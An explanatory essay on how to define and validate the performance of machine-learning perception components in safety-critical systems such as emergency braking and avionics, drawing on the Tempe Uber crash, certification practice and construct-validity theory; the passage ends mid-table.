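# Defining and measuring the performance of machine-learning components in safety-critical systems

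## Machine-learning components, safety-critical systems and the basic measures

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a program that finds pedestrians in camera images, engineers collect images, record where the pedestrians are, and run an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match those records. The approach spread quickly after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs far more accurately than earlier methods. Developers have since built such functions into driver-assistance systems, avionics and medical imaging, where a wrong output can injure or kill. They usually judge a function by its score on test data, but safety engineers need to know what harm the whole system might do, which they cannot determine from a test score alone.

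### Harm, risk, hazard and failure

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can cause harm, meaning injury to its users or other people, or damage to property or the environment. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives aircraft, cars and nuclear reactors as typical examples. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so engineers can compare a rare reactor meltdown with a common car crash on one scale. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts in a given context. For example, people accept more risk from an aircraft in military service than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers. Safety is therefore a matter of degree. In 2022 the fatality risk of commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight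 every day would be in a fatal accident about once every 25,000 years on average.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. Aviation engineers call it a failure condition. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines two related terms, "failure" and "error". A failure is an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, either because it has stopped or does the wrong thing. An error is a human mistake, for instance in the requirements or the design, that may cause a failure but is not itself a failure. Machine-learning engineers, however, use "error" for any wrong output of a model.

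A hazard can also arise when nothing has broken. For example, a detector can miss a man in dark clothing even though the camera and processor are working. Carmakers have one standard for malfunctions, ISO 26262, and another, ISO 21448, for hazards that come from the limits of a function that is working as designed. Most problems with trained models fall under ISO 21448.

### Model, component and system

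*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency-braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. When a radar detects an object ahead, ordinary code computes the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters, which outputs a box around any pedestrian it detects. A second network compares the image with the training images and rejects it if it differs too much. Hand-written rules then reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the braking controller applies full braking power.

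Each of the two networks is a model, a trained function that maps an input to an output. The machine-learning component consists of both models and the code that feeds them, checks them and combines their results. The system includes this component, the radar, the camera and the braking controller. A human driver acts as the system's backup.

Success or failure at one level does not guarantee the same result at the next. Borg and colleagues counted a box as correct only if it overlapped the true position well enough. In one of their images, the model drew a box that was much too small, so it counted as a false alarm. But a pedestrian was there, and braking would have been right if that pedestrian had been on a collision course. Conversely, a single wrong rejection by the second network can lose a pedestrian whom the first network had found, because in their design a rejected object stays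 rejected.

They identified two hazards at the system level. The car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It may also brake hard for no reason, which can be fatal and leaves the driver almost no chance to intervene.

How well the component must perform depends on the system around it, so the same score may be enough in one vehicle but not in another. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, uses the example of a detector that must identify pedestrians, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. If another sensor or a human can catch the detector's misses, engineers may set a lower requirement for it, provided they allow for people's tendency to trust automation too much.

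### Training, testing and generalization

The detector above was trained by supervised learning, in which every training input has a label, the answer that the model should give. The important property is generalization, meaning correct outputs on inputs not used in training. Reproducing the labels of the training images is little evidence of generalization, since a lookup table could do the same.

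Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, puts this in mathematical terms. Let f be the model and g the true function, usually unknown, that gives the required output for every input. The model generalizes perfectly if f(x) = g(x) for every possible input x. Real models do not, and the generalization error measures by how much they fall short. For yes-or-no outputs, with every wrong output counted equally, it is simply the probability of a wrong output in use:

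P(wrong) = the sum of P(x) over all inputs x for which f(x) ≠ g(x)

Here P(x) is the frequency with which x occurs in use. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so the probability comes only from which inputs occur. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because neither g nor P(x) is fully known. Engineers estimate it on test data, and the estimate holds only to the extent that the test data resemble the inputs the model will receive in use.

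The test data must also be new to the model. Borg and colleagues used a simulator with eight human figures and divided the data by figure. They used three figures for development, two for the developers' own tests, and three, including a child and a construction worker, for a final test run by engineers from another company. Within the development data, the team set aside about a fifth for tuning and kept all frames of each video on the same side of the split, since neighbouring frames are almost identical. This careful division tests generalization to unfamiliar people but not to a real street, because all the images came from one simulator and showed a rural road in clear daylight.

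### Recall, precision and miss rate

Suppose a detector runs on test images containing 1,000 pedestrians. It finds 950 of them, misses 50, and reports a pedestrian 100 times where there is none.

| | Detector reports a pedestrian | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present | 950 true positives | 50 false negatives |
| No pedestrian present | 100 false positives | no meaningful count |

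Three metrics, rules that turn a set of outputs into a number, follow from these counts:

- Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds: 950 / (950 + 50) = 0.95.
- Miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share that it misses: 50 / (950 + 50) = 0.05. Recall and miss rate always add up to one.
- Precision is the share of its reports that are right: 950 / (950 + 100), or about 0.905.

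The fourth cell would hold the true negatives, the cases in which the detector correctly reports nothing. These cannot sensibly be counted in an image, since almost every patch of road and sky would qualify. Borg and colleagues therefore limited false alarms to one per thousand images, rather than to a share of all the places where no pedestrian stood.

Precision also depends on how many pedestrians the test data contain. If the same detector ran on images with only 100 pedestrians, found 95 of them and again raised 100 false alarms, its recall would still be 0.95, but its precision would drop to 95 / 195, or about 0.49. Precision measured in a crowded city centre is therefore a poor guide to precision on an empty country road.

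Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. A detector attaches a confidence score to each box, and its developers choose the score above which a box counts as a detection. A lower threshold finds more pedestrians but tends to produce more false alarms. A detector that reported a pedestrian everywhere would have perfect recall but would keep the car from ever moving. Borg and colleagues set their threshold at 0.448 to stay within their limit on false alarms, so the model's measured recall depends partly on their earlier judgment about how much unnecessary braking to accept.

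### Verification and validation

Engineers check a safety-critical system through verification, which establishes whether it meets its stated requirements, and validation, which establishes whether those requirements are right for the intended use. The National Academies describe these as checking whether the system "is built correctly" and whether it was the right system to build.

The braking system's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so it could pass every verification test and still run over somebody lying in the road. Deciding whether the requirements may leave that person out is part of validation. Borg and colleagues validated the requirements partly by formal inspection, in which reviewers from several organisations read the document separately and then compared their findings. The reviewers found two missing requirements: that the component detect pedestrians of any size,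 and that it detect them whatever their appearance.

"Validation" has different meanings in machine learning and engineering. In machine learning, "validation data" are the part of the development data that developers use to tune a model. A model can therefore do well on its validation data without having been validated in the engineering sense.

### How engineers assure conventional software

Aviation has the most explicit rules, which require a failure condition to be rarer the worse its effects are. The FAA allows an average probability per flight hour of about 10⁻³ for minor effects, 10⁻⁵ for major ones, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic ones. Catastrophic effects usually include several deaths and the loss of the aircraft. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains one origin of the 10⁻⁹ figure. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying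 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of these should occur in the life of the fleet, the limit for each condition is about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Engineers divide such budgets among the parts of a system, but in conventional practice, as Pai explains, they assign numbers only to hardware. Hardware parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can estimate, whereas software flaws are present from the start and appear whenever an input triggers them. Engineers therefore assign software an assurance level, from A for the most severe consequences down to E, which determines how rigorously its developers must work.

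That work starts from written requirements. Under DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation guideline for software, developers had to meet 66 objectives at level A, 65 at level B, 57 at level C and 28 at level D. The objectives include reviews, tests, and records that trace each requirement to its code and tests. At level A, engineers derive tests from the requirements and measure whether those tests exercise the code's branches. A branch that none of these tests reaches suggests either unrequested code or requirements that lack detail.

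Rushby finds it puzzling that the rules limit how often a failure may occur while the objectives are all about correctness, since it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. He takes up an answer from earlier work by Littlewood and others, which is that more rigour raises the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. If that probability is p, the chance of failure on any one use is (1 − p) times the chance that an imperfect version would fail. Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error, though he gave part of the credit to the industry's caution and experience. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, came later.

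A trained model does not fit this practice because it has no written specification to trace. According to the National Academies, its specification is a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Nobody can formally define what makes an arrangement of pixels a car either, so engineers have to rely on testing. The argument from possible perfection also fails, because a detector with a measured miss rate of 5 per cent is certainly not perfect, however rigorously it was developed.

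Pai expects aviation regulators to respond by giving machine-learning components both an assurance level and a numerical target. They would then treat a model's wrong outputs somewhat like random hardware failures and use figures such as recall in the safety assessment, a role no measure of conventional software has had.

An engineer who learns that a pedestrian detector has a recall of 0.95 still does not know what counted as a correct output, or where the reference labels (the answers recorded as correct) came from and how reliable they are. The engineer also does not know under which operating conditions the 1,000 pedestrians appeared, which of the 50 misses and 100 false alarms could have led to harm, or how high an error rate the system can tolerate.

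## Why performance must be defined before it can be validated

Suppose the makers of an emergency-braking system say that its pedestrian detector performs well enough for city streets, and offer a recall of 0.95 as evidence. Nobody can check that statement without knowing what "performs well enough" means. The argument for defining performance first has four steps:

1. Validation tests a claim, so somebody must first state the claim.
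2. A claim about performance must name a quantity, for example the share of people ahead of the car that the detector finds early enough for the car to stop.
3. The specification of a trained model consists mainly of its training data, which name no such quantity.
4. A test score therefore supports a safety claim only together with further premises, and engineers must write these down and test them.

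Researchers in educational testing have long discussed the need for a stated claim. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. On this view, whether recall is a valid metric depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. A recall of 0.95 may be good evidence that a new version of a detector is better than the old one, but poor evidence that a car that uses it will stop for a child.

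The need for a quantity follows from how statisticians define performance. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, use a more general form of the generalization error described earlier. It is the average penalty over all inputs in some population, where a chosen rule sets the penalty for each output. "The detector performs well" doesn't specify the population, the source of the correct answers or the penalty rule, so engineers have to choose all three to get a number. Changing any of them can change the number for the same model.

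Training data do not fully define the required performance. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that any set of observations fits several rules that disagree about the next case. Suppose that every pedestrian in a data set is upright. The labels then fit both "mark every person" and "mark every upright figure". The two rules give the same answer for every image in the set but different answers for a man lying in the road. Collecting more images of the same kind will not show which rule is intended. The labels also do not show how much worse it is to miss someone at 20 metres than at 100, or how many misses are acceptable.

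### From a score to a safety claim

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the relation between a score and a conclusion as M ∧ A → I. The measurement M supports the inference I only together with the assumptions A, and the list of assumptions grows as the conclusion becomes more ambitious. Their scheme, applied to a detector with a recall of 0.95, gives four conclusions:

- The detector will find about 95 per cent of pedestrians in new images from the same source. This assumes that the test images are independent of the model and of each other, that they come from one unchanging source, and that there are enough of them.
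- It will find about 95 per cent in other data sets too. This assumes that its performance stays stable across cities, cameras and ways of scoring.
- It will find about 95 per cent of the people the car might hit. This assumes that the images represent those people and that the metric reflects success at finding them.
- The car is fit for sale. This assumes that the rule for approving it reflects the actual costs and benefits, treats different groups of people fairly and has no harmful wider effects.

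Statistical methods are most useful for estimating how well a network will perform on new images from the same source as the test images. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a network that recognises 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98 per cent. Allowing for the small sample lowers the figure to 96 per cent, and allowing for doubts about calibration, meaning how well the network's confidence matches how often it is right, lowers it to about 95 per cent. These adjustments make the estimate of recall more cautious, but they do not establish whether recall on such images is the right quantity to measure for a car on a motorway.

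Generalising from a test score to other data sets is riskier, as the history of ImageNet shows. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs used in a yearly contest. The winning error rate fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 3.57 per cent in 2015, and researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. Recht and colleagues later built a new test set by following the original procedure. Models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on it, though their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better, but not about how often a model errs elsewhere. Rankings are enough for tracking research, but a safety case has to show that misses are rare, and the best of ten detectors may still miss too many people.

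### Constructs and indicators

Using results on test images to draw conclusions about people the car might hit raises a problem that psychologists have studied since the 1950s. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use "construct" for an attribute, such as proneness to anxiety, that nobody can observe directly but that should affect how people do on a test. The quantity the tester computes is the indicator, and construct validity is the degree to which it supports conclusions about the construct.

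One of their examples is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when the students learn they have failed an exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. Other explanations become relevant once the tester says the test measures anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition, for instance, and the tester needs further evidence to rule that out.

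Recall, too, needs no interpretation when it only describes how many of 1,000 particular pedestrians a detector found in particular images. It becomes an indicator of a construct when engineers use it to claim that the detector is good at finding people the car might hit. Testing that claim directly, by counting the people the car does hit, would be unacceptable, so engineers depend on indirect evidence.

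Messick names two ways in which an indicator can fail to match its construct. One is construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow and leaves out part of what matters. For example, recall measures the share of pedestrians a detector found, but not how early it found them, how accurately it located them, or whether it tracked them from one image to the next.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in a score caused by something unrelated to the construct. It can make a test too easy: if most pedestrians in the images stand on zebra crossings, a detector can score well by responding to the stripes. It can also make a test too hard, as when a detector loses points for missing a spectator behind a stadium fence, whom the car could never reach. Both effects can occur in one data set, so a single recall figure may be too high for one purpose and too low for another.

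Repeating the measurement reveals neither problem. A fixed detector will score 0.95 every time it is run on the same images, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce a score while consistently missing part of its target. Comparing different measurements is more informative. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), scores that reflect one construct should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate them from scores for something else (discriminant validity). Detectors with higher recall on one set of street images should therefore tend to have higher recall on another, independently collected set. If recall correlated just as strongly with the ability to detect parked lorries, it might reflect general image quality more than the ability to detect people.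 Engineers would also need separate experiments to learn whether detectors with higher recall lead to fewer collisions.

Machine-learning researchers often do not properly define what they measure or justify how they measure it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that, of 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues, more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to. The review is evidence of a habit in the field, but it did not cover detectors and does not show that any particular safety metric is flawed.

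### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

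Uber's software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and used the class to predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as stationary. The software also used the object's earlier positions in its prediction, but discarded them whenever the class changed.

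| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, a laser sensor) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
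| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

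The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop the car within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could build up to 5 m/s³. Stopping from 44.6 mph within those limits takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The software also held back any braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid hard stops for false alarms, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

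How well did the software perform over those 5.6 seconds? The answer depends on the definition, as a calculation from the NTSB's timeline shows:

| What counts as correct | Time correct | Share of 5.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The software tracks an object where she is | 5.6 s | 100% |
| It classifies her as a pedestrian or a bicycle | 2.3 s | 41% |
| It classifies her as a pedestrian | 0 s | 0% |
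| It predicts that she will be fully in the car's way | 1.2 s | 21% |
| It predicts this early enough for a full stop | 0 s | 0% |

These seconds would be a complete success by a per-frame detection score, which measures only whether the software found an object in each image or sensor reading. By a path-prediction score, they would be a failure until shortly before the impact, and a total failure if a prediction had to come in time to be useful.

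Scoring the class in each frame would not be enough either, because it ignores the order of the errors. Two classifiers could each score 50 per cent over ten successive frames, one by being wrong five times and then right five times, the other by alternating. In Uber's design, the first would build up five frames of movement history, while the second would lose its history at every frame. The path predictor depended on a stable class, which a per-frame average does not measure.

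The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk as a contributing factor. It would therefore be wrong to blame the pedestrian's death on a bad metric. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites Tempe as a notable failure of safety requirements. That description fits the missing provision for people crossing mid-block, but it covers only part of what the investigators found.

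Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. The company told the NTSB that in a simulation the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own result, and the new version included other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions. But once the predictor can tolerate a switching class, a class score averaged over frames becomes a better guide to safe behaviour, even if the classifier's accuracy has not changed.

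### Why the data set is not enough

One reply to the argument is that the training data already are the model's specification, which is how the National Academies describe them. This reply has some merit, because photographs carry information about how people look that no written rule captures. A developer who wants a detector to recognise people in wheelchairs will achieve more by adding pictures of them to the training data than by adding a written requirement.

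A developer needs a reason from outside the data to add pictures of people crossing mid-block. If the data set were the whole specification, it could not be incomplete, and a set with no one crossing mid-block would be correct by definition. The National Academies therefore ask for requirements that govern which data engineers collect and how good the data must be.

The woman in Tempe is a hard case for this view. She was on foot, pushing a bicycle, and her class in a data set would depend on what the labellers happened to choose. Whether "bicycle" is an acceptable answer depends on what the car does with it. With that label, Uber's software predicted that she would travel along the lane when she was crossing it. Performance can still be defined without a complete rule for recognising people. A partial specification, which sets conditions that correct outputs must satisfy, may be enough to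 show that an answer is dangerous.

### Why testing the whole system is not enough

Other critics would test only the car, not the detector, because harm happens at the level of the car and good component scores do not guarantee a safe system. Reynolds points out that evidence for one step and separate evidence for the next do not add up to evidence for both together. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of pedestrians in test images, and a simulated car stops for every pedestrian whose position it receives. It does not follow that a car using the detector will stop for 95 per cent of pedestrians. The simulated car may have received perfect positions, and the people in the images may have been closer or easier to see than those on the road. To combine the two results, engineers must show that both concern the same system, population, conditions, outcome and period, or supply evidence that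 accounts for any differences.

The Tempe crash supports the critics on this point. The car had Volvo's emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB reports that when Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. In the simulation, Volvo's system identified her as a hazard at 50 metres. It would have done far better than Uber's software, even though Uber's had first detected her at roughly twice that distance. Volvo's model assumed perfect sensors, which favours its system.

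Testers of the whole car must still define what counts as a failure and the conditions under which the car must avoid it. The dangerous situation must also occur during testing. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and the software still had no provision for someone crossing mid-block. When the car fails a test, intermediate outputs help explain why. Investigators could trace the failure in Tempe because the car had recorded each class it assigned and each path it predicted.

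The objection is most persuasive for an end-to-end driving model, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. Such a model may have no separate detector whose recall could be defined. Engineers must instead define correct driving, for example by stating how much room the car must leave when someone crosses mid-block, at which speeds and in what light. The argument for defining performance first applies to the steering and braking commands as it did to the detector's outputs. It gives no reason to add a detector, although engineers may find it harder to locate the source of a failure without intermediate outputs.

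### When the definition comes from development

Developers may also object that they cannot define performance at the start because they learn what matters by building and testing. Cronbach and Meehl's example of the thermometer is a good precedent, because nobody could have written the final definition of temperature at the start. People began with a vague idea of temperature, based on how hot things felt. They noticed that mercury expanded as things felt hotter, and that different observers agreed better about the mercury than about the feeling. The mercury readings also fitted other regularities, such as the constant melting points of materials. Eventually the thermometer replaced touch as the standard, and a theory of heat explained why it worked.

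Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar process for benchmarks, in which researchers state a conclusion, list its assumptions, collect evidence for and against them, narrow the conclusion to fit, and repeat the process. Requirements for a detector will usually develop this way too, but each round still tests a stated version of the claim, even if a later round replaces it. The thermometer also had two advantages that helped it improve: its users had independent facts to check it against, and their early mistakes did little harm. With a car on public roads, a poor definition may be exposed by a death, and Uber stopped discarding movement history only after the crash.

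Changing the definition of performance after a test also creates a danger. Take the detector that finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 are mostly hidden behind parked cars, and that the detector misses 30 of these. If its developers decide after the test that hidden pedestrians do not count, recall rises from 0.95 to 940 / 960, or about 0.98, with no change to the model. The exclusion could be legitimate if another sensor covers such people, but if the only reason for it is the disappointing score, the new figure hides a hazard. Developers can revise the definition freely while they build the detector, but they must settle it before the final validation test. If they change it afterwards, they need fresh test data and a reason based on the car's intended use.

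## What counts as a correct output

An output is correct when it is the one the task requires. In Pai's notation, this means f(x) = g(x), where f is the model, g is the true function and x is the input. Recall, precision and miss rate all depend on this comparison, because counting an output as a miss requires knowing g(x).

His own example is a detector that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. Anyone who doubts an answer can go and look for the sign, so g has a definite value for each image even though nobody can write it as a formula. For a pedestrian detector, nobody has fully stated what g is if two people can know every fact about a scene and still disagree about whether the detector should have reported a pedestrian.

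According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), engineers can specify the correct output for every possible input only in the most trivial applications. For all other applications, they need a weaker definition of correctness that is still precise enough to determine when a detector fails to meet it.

### Hard cases

A "pedestrian detector" could be answering any of three questions about a spot in the scene, and in awkward cases the answers differ:

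| What the camera sees | Is there a human figure in the image? | Is someone there on foot? | Is someone there whom the car could hit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person on a poster | Yes | No | No |
| A reflection in a shop window | Yes | No | No |
| A wheelchair user crossing the road | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone pushing a bicycle across the road | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A person mostly hidden by a parked car | Only in part | Yes | Yes |

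Emergency braking depends mainly on the last column. A detector can miss every wheelchair user and still have perfect recall if the test labels follow the middle column, which excludes them. With labels that follow the first column, detecting a person on an advertisement counts as correct.

The answer for someone pushing a bicycle is the same in every column. As in Tempe, only the class is in doubt, and either class is acceptable if the car responds to both in the same safe way.

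The formula works only if the image determines the right answer, and the poster and the hidden person show that it sometimes doesn't. A photograph of a life-size poster can look exactly like a photograph of a person. Similarly, suppose that a view of a parked van looks the same whether or not someone is standing behind it, and that someone is there 3 times out of 10. A detector that always reports nothing for this view is wrong 3 times in 10, and one that always reports a person is wrong 7 times in 10. Training cannot reduce the error rate below 3 in 10 from that image alone. The component needs either more input, such as earlier frames or a second sensor, or a third permitted output, "someone may be hidden here".

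### Partial specification

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) proposes specifying whatever engineers can say for certain about correct outputs and leaving the rest to training. A specification consists of a precondition and a postcondition. For every input I that satisfies the precondition, I and its output F(I) must together satisfy the postcondition. A complete specification permits exactly one output for each legal input, while a partial one may permit several. Unlike a data set, a specification applies to every input, including those that were never collected.

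For a classifier that answers yes or no, the conditions can take several forms:

| Condition | Error it can expose | Error it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: a standing figure with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is a pedestrian | A miss of someone standing in full view | A miss of a wheelchair user, or of someone whose head is out of sight |
| Necessary: a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall | A false alarm for a tall lamp post | A false alarm for a litter bin |
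| Invariant: shifting the image content slightly does not change the answer | An answer that flips when the person appears a little further to the right | A miss in both images |
| Context: a figure in a shop window is not a pedestrian | A false alarm for a mannequin | A false alarm for a poster at a bus stop |

A detector violates a sufficient condition only by outputting "no" when the condition holds, so testing against sufficient conditions can reveal misses but not false alarms. Engineers also need necessary conditions, which can reveal only false alarms. Even together, the two kinds of condition don't determine the correct output for many inputs.

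The conditions can also mark correct outputs as wrong. A poster of a standing man meets the sufficient condition, so a detector that rightly ignores it would fail the check. Salay and Czarnecki allow for this by saying that their examples hold only with high likelihood. The shop-window condition is more dangerous. Someone standing on the pavement in front of a window appears inside its outline in the image, so a rule that ignores distance would discard the detection of a real person.

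Somebody has to decide how much an input can change before an invariant stops applying. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of shifting an image's content one pixel to the right, which should leave the classifier's answer unchanged. Taken literally, the rule applies again to the shifted image, and again after that. If the image shows a pedestrian and is 1,000 pixels wide, the pedestrian will be out of the picture after at most 1,000 shifts, but the required answer will still be "pedestrian". The same problem arises when snow or darkness is added a little at a time.

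"Leg", "torso" and "head" are also no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian". A program that checks the sufficient condition must first find the legs, and may need another trained model to do so. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body as a jointed wire frame that a program can fit to the image, though they concede that existing models of this type still learn partly from examples.

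Engineers can sometimes write a requirement that doesn't depend on the concept of a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki contrast "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with a requirement to detect all obstacles within that distance, which ordinary code can meet using radar and lidar. The wheelchair user and the person with the bicycle are both obstacles, so a car that stops for every obstacle doesn't need to classify them. It would still need to classify obstacles to choose between two when it can't avoid both, or to predict where a person will walk.

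Engineers can use partial specifications to check training data, guide training, and test the finished model. They can also use them to check outputs while a car is driving. For example, the simulated braking system built by Borg and colleagues rejects a detection of a pedestrian in mid-air. Salay and Czarnecki describe a more cautious use, in which the car treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian whenever the detector has low confidence.

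Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider partial specification viable but find it hard to say when such a specification is sufficient. One way to decide is to start from the part of the system that uses the output. *Safe AI* (2022) describes this for a controller that must keep a system within a set S of safe states. Engineers work out wp(controller)(S), the "weakest precondition", which is the set of all perception outputs that let the controller keep the system safe. The requirement on the component is then:

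perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S), for every x in S

Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop and its controller brakes when the reported distance to a person falls to 35 metres. A reported distance up to 5 metres too long is acceptable, because the car still starts braking in time. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a related idea called a perception contract, which assigns a set of outputs to each state of the system. The component's real output must fall within that set throughout a stated range of environments.

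This approach ties correctness to safety more directly than a list of body parts does. But a change to the controller can make a previously acceptable output wrong. Engineers must also understand the controller well enough to compute the set of acceptable outputs, and to test the component they must know the true state, including whether a person was there. *Safe AI* presents the method as an initial idea that still needs trials on demanding real systems.

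### Specifying the concept

*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* (Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) is a position paper that addresses what "pedestrian" means. It proposes extracting a "universally accepted benchmark" for such concepts, which is a description of what the concept covers. Engineers can compare this description with a data set or a model to find what is missing. Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) put the idea into practice in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*.

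WordNet, a database of English word meanings, defines a pedestrian as someone who travels by foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs or on roller skates. Barzamini and colleagues therefore searched Google's collection of digitised books for terms that often occur within a few words of "pedestrian", and filtered them down to 135. They also ran an object detector, and a program that describes relations between objects, on 52,010 images from five data sets of people. The result was a list of short statements, such as "pedestrian has wheelchair", "pedestrian is blind" and "pedestrian carrying umbrella".

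The list showed that each of the five data sets contained descriptions that the other four lacked: 250 in CrowdHuman, 231 in EuroCity Persons, and 6 in Caltech. The team then expanded CityPersons, a set of street images, with 2,797 images of kinds of pedestrian it had lacked. They trained one detector with the additions and one without, and compared their mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall over many confidence thresholds. On the two sets of images held back from training, the scores were 0.57 and 0.42 without the additions, and 0.71 and 0.54 with them.

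Part of that rise may have come from exposure to the new sources during training, because nearly half of the test images came from the same four data sets as the additions. A comparison with randomly chosen additions is fairer, and Barzamini and colleagues report that the targeted additions also gave better results than the random ones.

The experiment supports using the list to find gaps in data, but it does not make the list a definition of g. Nobody asked drivers, regulators or wheelchair users to accept the list, so it isn't yet the agreed benchmark that Rahimi and colleagues had in mind. It records what people write about and photograph. It includes "pedestrian riding motorcycle", and the automatic method also produced "pedestrian has motorist", which is a mistake. An engineer who reads "wheelchair" on the list knows to test for wheelchair users, but must still decide whether the component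 has to report a motorcyclist as a pedestrian.

### Human recognition as the standard

People can recognise pedestrians without being able to define them, so another approach uses human perception in place of a definition. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) proposed that a component must tolerate any change to an image that would not alter what a person perceives in it. As a demonstration, they added imperceptible noise to a street photograph. YOLO v4, a widely used object detector, then mistook a sign for a traffic light and detected a car that it had missed in the original.

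Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the proposal into a testable requirement for changes that people can see. They needed a measure of how much an image has changed to the human eye. The setting of an image filter won't do, because brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can hide it. They used an existing measure called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of the original's visual information survives, and defined visual change as:

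Δv = 1 − VIF

Δv is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and 1 if nothing of the original survives.

To choose realistic changes, Hu and colleagues went through a checklist of computer-vision hazards and kept eight digital alterations, including blur, frost, noise and altered brightness. About 2,000 people took part online. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds and said whether it contained a car. For each alteration, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images, which gave 40,000 answers, and the team collected another 40,000 for the unaltered originals. No participant saw two versions of the same image.

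The team then sorted the altered images by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. They set one limit, t_c, where accuracy dropped, and another, t_p, where people's answers stopped matching the answers given for the original image. Some of the limits for photographs from ImageNet were:

| Alteration | Limit for accuracy, t_c | Limit for consistency, t_p |
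|---|---|---|
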